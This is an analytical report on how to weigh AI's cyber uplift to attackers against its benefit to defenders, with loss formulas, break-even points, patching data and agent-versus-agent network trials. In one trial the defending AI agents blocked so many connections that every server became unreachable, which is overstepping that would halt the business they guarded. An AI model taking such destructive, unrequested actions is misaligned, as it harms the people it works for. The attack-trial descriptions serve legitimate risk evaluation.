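| Trailing organisations, protection built into their software | 40% | 80% | 10% | 3.2% |

Among trailing organisations, built-in protection averts eight times as much harm as the tools they choose to adopt. A survey covering only those tools would leave out this benefit.

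However, automatic fixes don't reach software a company wrote for itself, or products whose makers have gone out of business. Murphy and Stone also point out that systems are rarely exposed for lack of a fix, since many attacks succeed long after one is available. Built-in protection therefore works well for a small firm that does all its work on a cloud service, but poorly for a hospital or factory that depends on old equipment.

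Managed services are another way to deal with the shortage of staff. A company that monitors many customers can buy an AI tool once and use it for all of them. In ISC2's large survey, 20 per cent of respondents said that their organisations outsourced work to make up for missing skills, and 19 per cent that they brought in outside service providers. But customers still have to pay, and a third of respondents said that their organisations lacked the budget for enough staff. Murphy and Stone suggest that governments subsidise security services for smaller firms. Relying on a few providers is also risky, because one successful attack on a provider can affect all of its customers.

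Less skilled defenders may also gain more from AI, as novices did in Microsoft's first Copilot trial. A small firm whose only IT worker has little security training might therefore benefit more per user than a bank. The firm would benefit only if it collected alerts for that person to investigate, as the trial's organisers did for the novices.

The replies weaken the claim that trailing organisations will gain little from defensive AI, but not the claim that they will face more attacks. ISC2's data are consistent with the second claim. In the past year, 70 per cent of respondents at small organisations had experienced at least one AI-related security event, compared with 52 per cent at the largest. But this comparison depends on what respondents notice. Someone who handles all of a small firm's security will hear about every incident, while a specialist at a large company may not. An evaluator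 should report the result for trailing organisations separately, so that gains at well-protected firms do not hide their losses.

### Who adopts first

Attackers and defenders may use AI at very different rates in the first year because adoption takes time. Suppose half of attackers (weighted by the losses they cause) adopt a model at a steady pace over six months, while half of defenders do so over 18 months. Average adoption in the first year is then 37.5 per cent among attackers and 16.7 per cent among defenders. Using the final figure of 50 per cent for both would make the first-year estimate of harm enabled a third too high and triple the estimate of harm averted.

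Regulated organisations have reasons to adopt AI security tools slowly. Bengio and colleagues note that there are no standard methods for checking the quality of these tools, which makes them hard to adopt where reliability is essential. Attackers don't need to meet any such standard. In ISC2's smaller survey, only 21 per cent of security teams in financial services and 16 per cent in the public sector had integrated AI tools, compared with 38 per cent in industrial firms.

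But fewer rules don't guarantee faster adoption. Hughes and colleagues found criminals struggling with AI, and a criminal who relies on a commercial model risks leaving evidence with its developer. Adoption could speed up suddenly if a few skilled people packaged AI into services that others could rent. Bengio and colleagues report that underground markets already sell ready-made AI tools. Hughes and colleagues consider an extreme outcome, in which one person could buy a largely automated criminal gang, and a milder one, in which chatbots make it easier to get into cybercrime but leave the business much as it is.

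### When developers restrict access

A developer that restricts a model decides which groups can adopt it. A count of the organisations with access can greatly understate the harm averted, especially if some of them make software. Suppose 200 organisations get early access, and 190 of them use the model only to protect themselves. Those 190 bear 1 per cent of the country's losses and cut them by 10 per cent, which reduces the total by 0.1 per cent. The other ten make software for organisations that bear half of all losses. If customers with 60 per cent of those losses install the resulting fixes, and each cuts its losses by 2 per cent, the total falls by another 0.6 per cent, six times the reduction from the other 190 organisations.

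Restrictions can also reduce the number of defenders who use a model. When Anthropic disabled two models worldwide in response to the US order of June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. Their adoption of those models fell to zero, although they could switch to others. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a leading developer negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a fallback.

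Attackers can use the same fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network, once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. The testers had disabled the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary user of those models would probably have done worse.

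The calculation should therefore compare a restricted model with the best alternative available to each group. Suppose the restricted model would raise the losses that a group of attackers causes from $100 million to $130 million a year, and an open-weight model already raises them to $110 million. Keeping the restricted model from that group then prevents $20 million of harm a year. The same comparison should be made for defenders who lose access. If the restricted model would cut their losses by $10 million a year and the open-weight model cuts them by $4 million, the restriction costs them $6 million a year.

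## Combine both sides and find the break-even point

Once both results are percentage changes in expected annual loss, combining them is simple arithmetic. In an invented industry, criminals make 100,000 attempts a year to break into companies. Without AI, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000, so the industry loses $1 billion a year.

The table lists the calculation's inputs. A measured input comes directly from a study, an estimated one is inferred from data that don't measure it directly, and an assumed one is a choice. The defenders' side has a cautious case and a favourable one.

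| Input | Value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, success rate and average loss without AI | 100,000; 2%; $500,000 | Assumed | Round numbers |
| Share of attackers using AI, weighted by losses | 50% | Assumed | Middle of the range from 10% to 90% |
| Success rate of attackers with AI | 1.4 times as high | Assumed | Same as raising one step of a chain from 50% to 70% |
| Attempts by attackers with AI | 1.1 times as many | Assumed | No trial measures this |
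| Cut in defenders' response time | 30% | Measured | Live-operations study of Security Copilot |
| Response elasticity, cautious case | 0.2 | Estimated | IBM's data on breach costs |
| Response elasticity, favourable case | 1 | Assumed | Twice the top of the range that the evidence supports |
| Defenders' adoption, weighted by losses | 40% or 90% | Assumed | Surveys that count organisations or staff give 28% to 77% |

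The cut in response time is the only measured value, and its confidence interval extends almost to zero. The example also applies this cut to the whole response, including the initial wait, which the study left out.

Attackers with AI make 1.1 times as many attempts and succeed 1.4 times as often, so they cause 1.54 times as much harm. Half of the losses come from attackers who use AI, so the total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.54, or 1.27 times the baseline. The increase of 0.27 times the baseline is the harm enabled, which is $270 million.

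Faster response by defenders reduces total loss by approximately the elasticity times the cut in response time times the adoption rate. That is 0.2 × 30% × 40%, or 2.4 per cent, in the cautious case, and 1 × 30% × 90%, or 27 per cent, in the favourable one. The exact elasticity formula gives 2.8 per cent in the cautious case and the same 27 per cent in the favourable one.

| | Cautious case | Favourable case |
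|---|---|---|
| Loss without AI | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Loss if only attackers have AI | $1,270 million | $1,270 million |
| Fall in loss from defenders' AI | 2.4% | 27% |
| Loss if both sides have AI | $1,240 million | $927 million |
| Net risk | +$240 million | −$73 million |

The attackers and the time that AI saves each defender are the same in both cases. Net risk changes sign because elasticity and adoption differ, and the trials of defensive tools did not measure either factor.

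### Why the effects multiply

In the favourable case, attackers' AI raises losses by 27 per cent and defenders' AI cuts them by 27 per cent. Subtracting one percentage from the other gives a net risk of zero, but the industry actually loses $73 million less than it did without AI. The defenders' tools remove 27 per cent of $1,270 million, not of $1,000 million, so they also prevent 27 per cent of the harm that AI enabled. As a formula,

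*Net risk = baseline × ((1 + a) × (1 − d) − 1) = baseline × (a − d − a × d)*

where *a* is the proportional rise in losses from attackers' AI and *d* is the proportional fall from defenders' AI. Subtraction leaves out the last term, *a × d*. If both effects are 5 per cent, that term is only a quarter of one per cent of the baseline, but it grows quickly as the effects get larger.

Multiplication assumes that the tools work equally well against attackers who use AI and those who don't. If attackers with AI could evade the tools completely, the tools would prevent only 27 per cent of the $500 million in losses that the other attackers cause, and net risk would be +$135 million. Net risk would be zero if the tools also prevented 17.5 per cent of the losses caused by attackers with AI. Researchers could test the assumption by giving defenders a mixture of attacks prepared with and without AI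 and comparing how many of each they stop.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, allows for both possibilities in a single formula. Bono, who also ran the phishing trial, models the odds of a breach instead of its probability:

*Odds of a breach = odds without AI × attackers' multiplier ÷ (1 + defenders' gain)*

The defenders' gain shrinks as attackers invest more in AI. If the attackers' multiplier is 1.4 and the defenders' gain is 0.4, the odds of a breach are the same as without AI. If attackers' AI halves the defenders' gain to 0.2, the odds are 17 per cent higher than without AI. When breaches are rare, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so multiplying the odds gives nearly the same answer as multiplying the probabilities.

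This model measures each side's use of AI on an abstract scale of intensity, so an evaluator can't put trial results directly into it. Bono also derives an "arms race ratio", the effect of one more unit of attackers' AI divided by the effect of one more unit of defenders' AI. A ratio below 1 means only that the next unit on each side would favour defenders. Net risk could still be positive if attackers had already adopted much more AI than defenders.

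### The break-even point

The break-even point is the defender effect at which harm averted, including the AI-enabled harm that the tools prevent, exactly cancels harm enabled. In the example, 1.27 × (1 − *d*) has to equal 1, so *d* is 1 − 1 ÷ 1.27, or about 21 per cent. In general,

*Break-even cut in losses = a ÷ (1 + a)*

If attackers raise losses by 5 per cent, defenders can offset the rise with a 4.8 per cent cut, but if attackers double losses, defenders have to halve them to break even.

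If response times are 30 per cent shorter, elasticity × adoption must reach about 0.71 to cut losses by 21 per cent. The next table gives the elasticity needed at different adoption rates.

| Adoption, weighted by losses | Elasticity needed, shortcut | Elasticity needed, exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 71% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The evidence on breach costs supports elasticities from 0 to 0.5. Defenders in this example would therefore not break even through faster response alone, even if they all adopted the tool. With full adoption and an elasticity of 0.5, they would need to cut response times by 38 per cent. They could also reduce losses in other ways, such as missing fewer attacks or fixing more flaws. In the cautious case, these would have to cut the remaining losses by about 19 per cent.

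A break-even point is safer to report than a net risk of "+$240 million", partly because it doesn't depend on the baseline. Defenders would need the same 21 per cent cut whether the industry lost $100 million or $10 billion a year. The tenfold uncertainty about the global cost of cybercrime therefore doesn't affect whether AI raises or lowers losses, only by how much. People who disagree about elasticity can also agree on the break-even point, and anyone who later measures elasticity can compare the result with it.

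Security regulators have used the method for the same reason. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, studied a proposed US rule on the documents people need to enter the country by land. They had no reliable estimate of how many terrorist attacks the rule would prevent, so they calculated that it would have to cut expected terrorism losses by 7 to 13 per cent to cover its cost, or by 14 to 26 per cent if those losses were half as large. The baseline loss mattered because they compared the benefit with a fixed dollar cost. It would matter here too if an evaluator added the price of the defenders' tools.

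LaTourrette and Willis caution that a break-even analysis shows how large an effect a measure needs to have but doesn't predict its actual effect. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, objects more strongly that officials who use the method because they can't estimate a quantity must still judge whether it is above or below a threshold, and they may be no better at that. This objection is weaker when the threshold is far from the plausible values. We can be fairly confident that elasticity is below 0.71, but if the break-even elasticity were 0.3, the evidence could not show whether the actual elasticity was above or below it.

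Farber also warns about unlikely but very large harms. Suppose defenders' tools cut losses by 20 per cent, which would offset a rise of up to 25 per cent. Suppose also that attackers' AI has a 90 per cent chance of raising losses by 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of raising them by 300 per cent. On a baseline of $1 billion, losses would fall by $120 million in the likely case and rise by $2.2 billion in the unlikely one. Defenders would have a 90 per cent chance of doing better than break-even, but expected net risk would be +$112 million. An evaluator should therefore report expected net risk as well as the chance of breaking even.

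### Carry the ranges through

To show which uncertainties matter, the table starts from the cautious case, which has a net risk of +$240 million, and varies one input at a time across a plausible range.

| Input | Range | Net risk |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of attackers with AI | 1 to 4.3 times as high | +$25 million to +$1.8 billion |
| Share of attackers using AI | 10% to 90% | +$29 million to +$450 million |
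| Baseline loss | $200 million to $2 billion | +$48 million to +$479 million |
| Response elasticity | 0.5 to 0 | +$194 million to +$270 million |
| Cut in response time | 51% to 0% | +$218 million to +$270 million |
| Defenders' adoption | 77% to 28% | +$211 million to +$249 million |

The break-even point depends most on the attackers' success rate. Its upper value, 4.3, comes from the Shenzhen trial, and at that value defenders would have to cut losses by 65 per cent to break even. A better attack trial would therefore narrow the estimate more than a better survey of adoption.

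None of these changes makes net risk negative on its own, but a combination can. If elasticity, adoption and the cut in response time are all at their most favourable values, the exact formula gives a net risk of about −$23 million. All three are unlikely to be that favourable at once, so the evaluator also needs to know how probable each combination is.

The next table combines three possible effects on defenders with three on attackers. Each cell gives the change in total losses, and the figures are invented.

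| | Defenders cut losses by 2% | Defenders cut losses by 10% | Defenders cut losses by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers raise losses by 5% | +3% | −6% | −21% |
| Attackers raise losses by 27% | +24% | +14% | −5% |
| Attackers raise losses by 100% | +96% | +80% | +50% |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, AI has a two-in-three chance of raising losses, and losses rise by 26 per cent on average. But the two sides may not be independent, since a more capable model could help both. If small effects on one side always come with small effects on the other, and large with large, only the combinations on the diagonal from top left to bottom right are possible. Losses then rise in every case, by 22 per cent on average. A Monte Carlo calculation repeats this with thousands of combinations, and it should sample the attackers' and defenders' values as a pair for the same AI system.

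The ranges chosen for the inputs can also change the result. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compared four ways of releasing an AI model across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3 per cent when they were wide. Commey stresses that these shares are not probabilities. Treating them as probabilities would require grounds for assuming that every combination is equally likely.

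### A published estimate that leaves out defence

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues published an estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would enable $67.9 billion of harm a year if the public could use it through an online service. The estimate sets the benefit to defenders to zero.

They divide the $500 billion annual cost of cybercrime among ten kinds of attack, grouped into five tiers by the attackers' skill. For each kind, they multiply the extra attempts that AI would bring by the chance of success and the average loss. In phishing for passwords, for example, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 per cent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. AI adds 20 per cent more attempts, and 12 per cent of those succeed, which raises the cost by $19.2 billion.

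The two lowest tiers account for $49.65 billion of the total. They cover phishing, email fraud against businesses, common malware and ransomware against small firms. Anterola and colleagues think that defenders' AI is most mature against these attacks, so they test what happens if it offsets part of the $49.65 billion. The last column of the table applies the same percentages to all losses in the two tiers, including those that occur without AI.

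| Defensive offset | Published result: offset applies only to the harm AI adds | Net risk if it applies to all low-skill losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion | +$67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion | −$9.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion | −$86.9 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion | −$164.3 billion |

The columns differ so much because low-skill attacks cost $260 billion a year in the baseline. A filter that stops phishing emails written with AI would probably also stop some written without it. If defenders' tools cut all low-skill losses by 22 per cent, they would offset the entire $67.9 billion, including the part from skilled attackers.

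The last column is probably too favourable to defenders, however. Many of these tools are already in use and have already lowered the baseline losses, so only further improvements should count. Both columns also rely on an attack-side estimate that may be too low, because Anterola and colleagues apply the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers in the lowest three tiers reached the same rates, they would add about $97 billion.

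The researchers say that most of the inputs are their own assumptions, including the number of attempts, the success rates, the average losses and the effect of restricting access. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, so the large share of low-skill attacks is a modelling choice, not a finding. Their belief that defenders' AI is mature against such attacks is also a judgement. They did not use Monte Carlo sampling to carry ranges of input values through the calculation.

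The main inputs from elsewhere are GovAI's $500 billion total and Mythos Preview's six completions in ten runs of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network. Anterola and colleagues base their assumption that 60 per cent of the extra attacks on large companies succeed on the second input. Multiplying their figures for the separate steps of such an attack gives only 8.4 per cent, and they don't resolve the discrepancy. Most of the total attributed to the model doesn't depend on the test, since a model that never completed the network would still be responsible for $49.9 billion a year.

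Their main conclusion, that public access would enable more than $1 billion of harm a year, holds under most changes to these inputs. They adapt the $1 billion threshold from the single-incident limit in California's SB 53. If the global baseline is $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the enabled harm is still $13.6 billion. If defenders cancel all the AI-enabled harm in the two lowest tiers, $18.25 billion remains, and replacing the 60 per cent success rate with 8.4 per cent reduces that to about $2.8 billion. Only all three changes together bring the result below $1 billion, to about $550 million.

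The calculation estimates the harm that AI enables but not how much defenders' AI reduces ordinary attacks, so it can't show whether net risk is positive. This omission also makes it less useful for decisions about access. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm at $320 million a year if only vetted customers can use the model, but that figure leaves out any defensive work that the restriction prevents.

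### Models that include both sides

A few published models include defenders' gains, but none converts trial results into a net risk in dollars. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a 48-week race over newly found software flaws. Attackers have to find a flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the defenders' patch. Defenders have to find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch. Installing it everywhere then takes about nine weeks. Each side attempts one step a week, and the AI model it uses determines its chance of success.

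A panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated those chances for five AI models. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to the much more capable Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent, but the defenders' total loss fell by 4 per cent. The estimated chances suggest why the loss changed so little. For a single flaw, the average time to build an exploit falls from about 39 weeks to 7, while the average time to release a patch falls from about 35 weeks to 10. On average, the exploit now comes before the patch, but the patch also ends the exposure much sooner. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had the previous model, the loss was 28 per cent lower than when both had it.

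These results don't measure net risk as defined here, because both sides already have AI in the baseline. The loss also includes a small charge for each defender action, so it mixes defence spending with harm. The capability estimates come from simulated experts, not trials.

Commey derives a break-even point for a different decision: whether to publish a model or keep it under the developer's control. Suppose publication would let skilled attackers do an extra $100 million of harm a year until they found a substitute. Its other effects, including help for defenders and misuse by less skilled attackers, would bring a net benefit of $30 million a year. Withholding the model would prevent the $100 million of annual harm only until the skilled attackers found a substitute, but would give up the $30 million every year. With the 35 per cent annual discount rate in Commey's illustration, the two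 options are equal if attackers would take an average of 1.2 years to find a substitute, and publication does less harm if they would find one sooner.

This version of Commey's model subtracts defenders' gains from attackers' gains, so it leaves out the *a × d* term. It also requires an "exchange rate" between the harm a unit of attacker capability creates and the harm an equivalent unit of defender capability removes. Commey uses illustrative values throughout. Trials could eventually supply better ones, but someone would first have to convert both sides' results into harm.

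Other models are less closely tied to data. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* relates attackers' and defenders' capabilities in a formula, but the alliance doubts that anyone could measure the variables cleanly, even in principle. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the number of attackers targeting a flaw can grow until it is patched, and defenders have to improve both discovery and patching enough to stay ahead. A trial that measured only how quickly defenders find flaws could not show that they had reached the break-even point.

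## Allow for how each side responds to the other

The break-even calculation held fixed how much attackers' AI raises losses and what share of losses defenders' AI removes. In practice, both numbers change as each side adapts to the other. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) gives an example in its model of phishing. Sending a company more emails raises the chance that somebody clicks, but also the chance that an employee or a filter spots one, which in the model exposes the whole campaign. The attacker therefore sends the number of emails that gives the best chance of getting in unnoticed.

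| Who writes the emails | Chance of a click, per email | Chance that the filter spots it, per email | Best number of emails | Chance of getting in unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| AI | 30% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
| AI, against a better filter | 30% | 25% | 2 | 28% |

Suppose researchers test the better filter against the nine-email campaigns that used to work best. On Lohn and Jackson's figures, the attackers' success rate would fall from 84 to 7 per cent. But attackers who noticed the filter would send two emails instead of nine and succeed 28 per cent of the time. The researchers would conclude that the filter stops 92 per cent of successful attacks, when it would stop only 66 per cent once attackers adapted.

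Small changes in speed can also have large effects. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who have to get past a series of defences before anyone detects them. In a simple version with ten defences, where detection takes as long on average as getting past one defence, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If attackers double their speed, one in 58 does. However, defenders can slow an attack, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts. Attackers may therefore not use all the speed that a trial measures.

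Defenders' use of AI can also give attackers more to gain. In the earlier example using Bono's formula, attackers who halved a defensive gain of 0.4 raised the odds of a breach by 17 per cent. Halving a gain of 2 would raise the odds by 50 per cent. Defenders with the larger gain are still safer, but an early advantage for defence can shrink as defenders invest more.

### Do both sides find the same flaws?

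A defender who fixes a software flaw averts harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it:

*Harm averted = flaws fixed × chance that attackers would have used each one × average loss*

The UK pilot on public organisations' code produced 407 findings. If attackers would have used 2 per cent of them, fixing them all would stop attackers from using about eight flaws. At 20 per cent, the figure would be about 81.

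Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that defenders and attackers find few of the same flaws, so defenders who search for flaws do little to reduce the supply available to attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, report that the most sophisticated study at that point supported Rescorla, though not conclusively. They also suggest that automated tools might find more of the same flaws than people do. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, each flaw defenders find could be worth more than in the past. Evaluators could test this by running two models separately on the same code and counting the flaws that both find.

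When the overlap is low, finding a flaw can add to the harm. Once a software company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to identify the flaw, then attack organisations that have not installed the patch. Suppose a flaw would cause $10 million of damage if attackers found it first, and $1 million if they learned of it from the patch. Publishing the patch reduces expected harm only if attackers had more than a 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw themselves. The threshold is lower for software that updates itself, because attackers have less time to use what they learn.

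### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe model the race to find zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before anyone has publicly disclosed them. In the simplest version, each side finds flaws at random from a fixed number:

*Expected zero-days = flaws attackers find × share of all flaws that defenders have missed*

The table shows what happens if a program has ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort.

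| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides put in little effort, they mostly find different flaws, so more effort gives attackers more zero-days. At higher levels of effort, defenders find so many of the flaws that few are left for attackers to use. If AI doubles the number of flaws each side finds from two to four, the number of zero-days rises by half, but if it doubles that number from four to eight, zero-days fall by a third. The same uplift to both sides can therefore raise or lower risk, depending on how thoroughly defenders were already searching.

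This result depends on defenders being able to find nearly all the flaws. Lohn and Jackson describe how quickly discoveries dry up with the formula

*Discoveries per week = starting rate ÷ weeks of searching^α*

where a small α means that the searcher keeps finding new kinds of flaw. For a simple automated method that feeds random variations of data into a program, α was between 2 and 4, and discoveries almost stopped after a few months. For the people who took part in a programme of rewards for reporting flaws, it was about 0.4, and the model has them still finding flaws ten years later.

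A tool that finds flaws quickly but soon runs out of new ones suits defenders, who can use it before release and leave little for attackers to find. A more creative tool might keep finding flaws in software already in use, which would delay when defence gains the advantage. Developers also keep writing new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run only if defenders can find most of the flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

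Murphy and Stone point out that the later advantage also requires defenders to make the investment, which trailing organisations may not do. If defenders find nothing in the ten-flaw example, every flaw that attackers find becomes a zero-day, so AI that doubles the number of flaws attackers find also doubles the number of zero-days.

The pattern may not apply to fraud or stolen passwords either. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* reviews nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer.

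### The delay in installing patches

Even when defenders find a flaw first, their customers remain exposed until they install the patch. Lohn and Jackson divide the race after disclosure into three delays: writing the patch, installing it and writing an exploit. A system is exploitable if it lacks the patch and a working exploit exists, so

*Share of systems exploitable = share unpatched × chance that an exploit exists*

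Developers had written 78 per cent of patches by the time the flaws became public. For the other flaws, the exploitable share of systems peaks at 41 per cent after 55 days and is still 8.5 per cent after a year. Writing these patches instantly would lower the peak only to about 36 per cent, because most of the delay comes from installation. In the model, half of systems have installed an available patch after about 100 days.

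The next table applies Lohn and Jackson's figures to flaws that have a patch ready at disclosure. It shows how long each system is exploitable on average.

| | Exploits take as long to write as in the original data | Attackers have exploits at once |
|---|---|---|
| Installation at the original speed | 85 days | 144 days |
| Installation five times as fast | 11 days | 29 days |

Instant exploits would increase exposure by about 70 per cent. But if organisations also installed patches five times as fast, exposure would be about a third of its original level. An evaluator could convert these figures into harm by multiplying the days of exposure by the chance of an attack per exposed day and by the average loss.

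The model's installation data come from 2008 to 2014, and some organisations now patch much faster. Halstead and Righetti cite Microsoft figures for a set of serious flaws in its Exchange email software in 2021. Organisations had patched 80 per cent of servers within 10 days and more than 92 per cent within 23 days, but they knew attackers were already using the flaws. For widely used software in general, Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90 per cent of patching takes between two weeks and three months.

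More recent data are less encouraging. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations from November 2024 to October 2025. According to CyberScoop, they took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier. They had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38 per cent. The 43-day median therefore probably covers only finished repairs, in which case the typical wait is longer. Abbasi (2026), a researcher at Qualys, the security company that supplied the repair records, writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that defenders are working harder but still falling behind.

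Attackers often have an exploit well before 43 days are up. Lohn and Jackson estimate, from a curve fitted to a public database, that exploits exist for 26 per cent of flaws within a week of disclosure and 48 per cent by day 43. The curve predates models such as Claude Mythos, so it probably understates how fast attackers can now work.

Verizon also found that software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as attackers' most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. This is not good evidence of harm enabled by AI. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, and attributes the shift to slow and incomplete patching.

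Halstead and Righetti expect AI to speed up finding flaws, writing exploits and writing patches more than installing patches. They therefore think that releasing a more capable model would increase risk in the short term, which they put at two weeks to three months. After that, the release could raise or lower risk, depending on how many flaws models keep finding in released software, how much new software developers write, and how many flaws developers fix before release.

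Because of this timing, whether net risk is positive or negative can depend on the period an evaluator chooses. Suppose a new model raises an industry's weekly losses by $5 million for 12 weeks, then keeps them $1 million below their original level as patches reach more systems. Net risk is +$20 million in the first year and −$52 million in the second. A trial limited to the first month would miss the later benefit, and the early rise in losses would be hidden in an average over several years.

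The timing also affects how much defenders gain from early access. If 90 per cent of patching takes at most three months, a four-month head start leaves at least a month to find the flaws and write the patches. But at the installation speed in Lohn and Jackson's model, 43 per cent of systems would still be exposed after four months, even if every patch were ready on the first day.

### When faster repair discourages attackers

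So far, faster repair has reduced harm by leaving attackers less time. It can also make an attack less worthwhile to begin with. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study this effect for organisations that run AI systems. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits to a plan and the other responds after seeing it. Here the defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing the damage after an attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search. Whoever finds the flaw first wins the race:

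*Chance of a break-in = attacker's discovery rate ÷ (attacker's discovery rate + defender's discovery rate)*

The attacker benefits for as long as the break-in lasts, so the other important quantity is

*Expected time under attack = chance of a break-in ÷ repair rate*

The attacker chooses the effort that maximises the benefit from that time minus the cost of searching. At that level of effort,

*Chance of a break-in = 1 − √(defender's discovery rate × repair rate ÷ T)*

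where *T* is the attacker's benefit per unit of time, multiplied by the discovery rate that each unit of effort buys, and divided by the cost of that unit. Once the defender's two rates multiplied together reach *T*, the attacker does best by not searching at all.

In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical example, *T* is 4 and both of the defender's rates start at 1. The table shows the effect of making repair 65 per cent faster. The middle row gives the answer an evaluator would get by assuming the attacker doesn't react.

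| | Attacker's effort | Chance of a break-in | Expected time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original repair speed | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Faster repair, same effort | 1 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Faster repair, attacker responds | 0.56 | 36% | 0.22 |

If losses are proportional to time under attack, faster repair prevents 39 per cent of them when the attacker's effort stays the same and 57 per cent when the attacker responds. IBM's breach-cost data can't capture this extra benefit because they cover only breaches that happened. The range of response elasticities used earlier, from 0 to 0.5, may therefore be too low where attackers can see how fast an organisation responds.

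In the same model, if AI doubles the attacker's discovery rate per unit of effort, *T* rises to 8 and the expected time under attack rises from 0.50 to 0.65. Repair would have to become 22 per cent faster to break even at 0.50, or 29 per cent faster if the attacker did not react to the faster repair.

Finding flaws faster can make attackers search harder. If the defender's discovery rate rises from 0.25 to 1 in the original example, the attacker raises its effort from 0.75 to 1 to keep up, but the chance of a break-in still falls from 75 to 50 per cent. A company that judged its defences by how much attackers probed its systems would wrongly conclude that its defences had got worse.

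Defenders may also respond to better repair tools by spending less on prevention. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's cases, where attacks are cheap, a defender who can invest in repair as well as discovery moves money from discovery to repair. This leaves the chance of a break-in at 58 per cent but cuts the expected time under attack from 0.58 to 0.25. A count of successful attacks would show no benefit, although losses would be less than half as large.

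Majumdar and Chavan chose these values for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks. The effect should be weaker where attackers can't observe the defences, or where they get most of their reward at once, as when a ransomware gang locks a company's files. Some attacks may also move to other victims.

### Trials with attackers and defenders

Researchers can avoid much of the conversion by having attackers and defenders compete in the same trial, because the attackers' success rate then already includes the effect of defenders' time savings. For example, if attacks succeed 10 per cent of the time when neither side has AI and 15 per cent when both do, AI has raised attackers' success rate by half.

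In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran part of such a trial on simulated company networks. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 attacked each network, first with no defender and then against a defending agent that could change passwords, block connections and isolate computers. The defender ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own equipment. In the first set of tests, the attacker had an hour to collect "flags", pieces of data that stand for a successful theft.

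| Defence | Flags taken, 6 computers | Flags taken, 30 computers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on a single computer | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with control of all computers | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The attacker took almost the same number of flags against either defending model. Guarding one computer did little, because the attacker could use the same flaw on a neighbouring one. The agent that controlled the whole network stopped every theft, at a cost of $1.31 to $6.41 a session.

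But on the larger network, the successful defenders blocked so many connections that every server became unreachable. A real company that did this would halt its own business, a loss the trial did not measure. An evaluator should subtract the harm such an outage would cause from the harm averted, or require defenders to keep the servers running during the trial.

The second set of tests used two more realistic networks. The defender had administrators' passwords and a full description of the network, and started 30 minutes before the attacker.

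| Network | Defender | Length of attack | Computers taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 4 hours 11 minutes | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 hours 9 minutes | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 hours 45 minutes | 11 of 13 |
| Hospital group and government agency | None | About 48 hours over five sessions | All |
| Hospital group and government agency | Opus 4.6 | 6 hours 53 minutes | 0 of 15 |
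| Hospital group and government agency | alias2-mini | 4 hours 39 minutes | 0 of 15 |

At the technology company, the benefit of the Opus defender depends on the unit used to measure it. The attacker compromised 45 per cent fewer computers and needed three times as long, but still gained control of the central system that manages everyone's accounts. If a thief needs only that control, the defence prevented no loss unless the delay gave someone time to step in.

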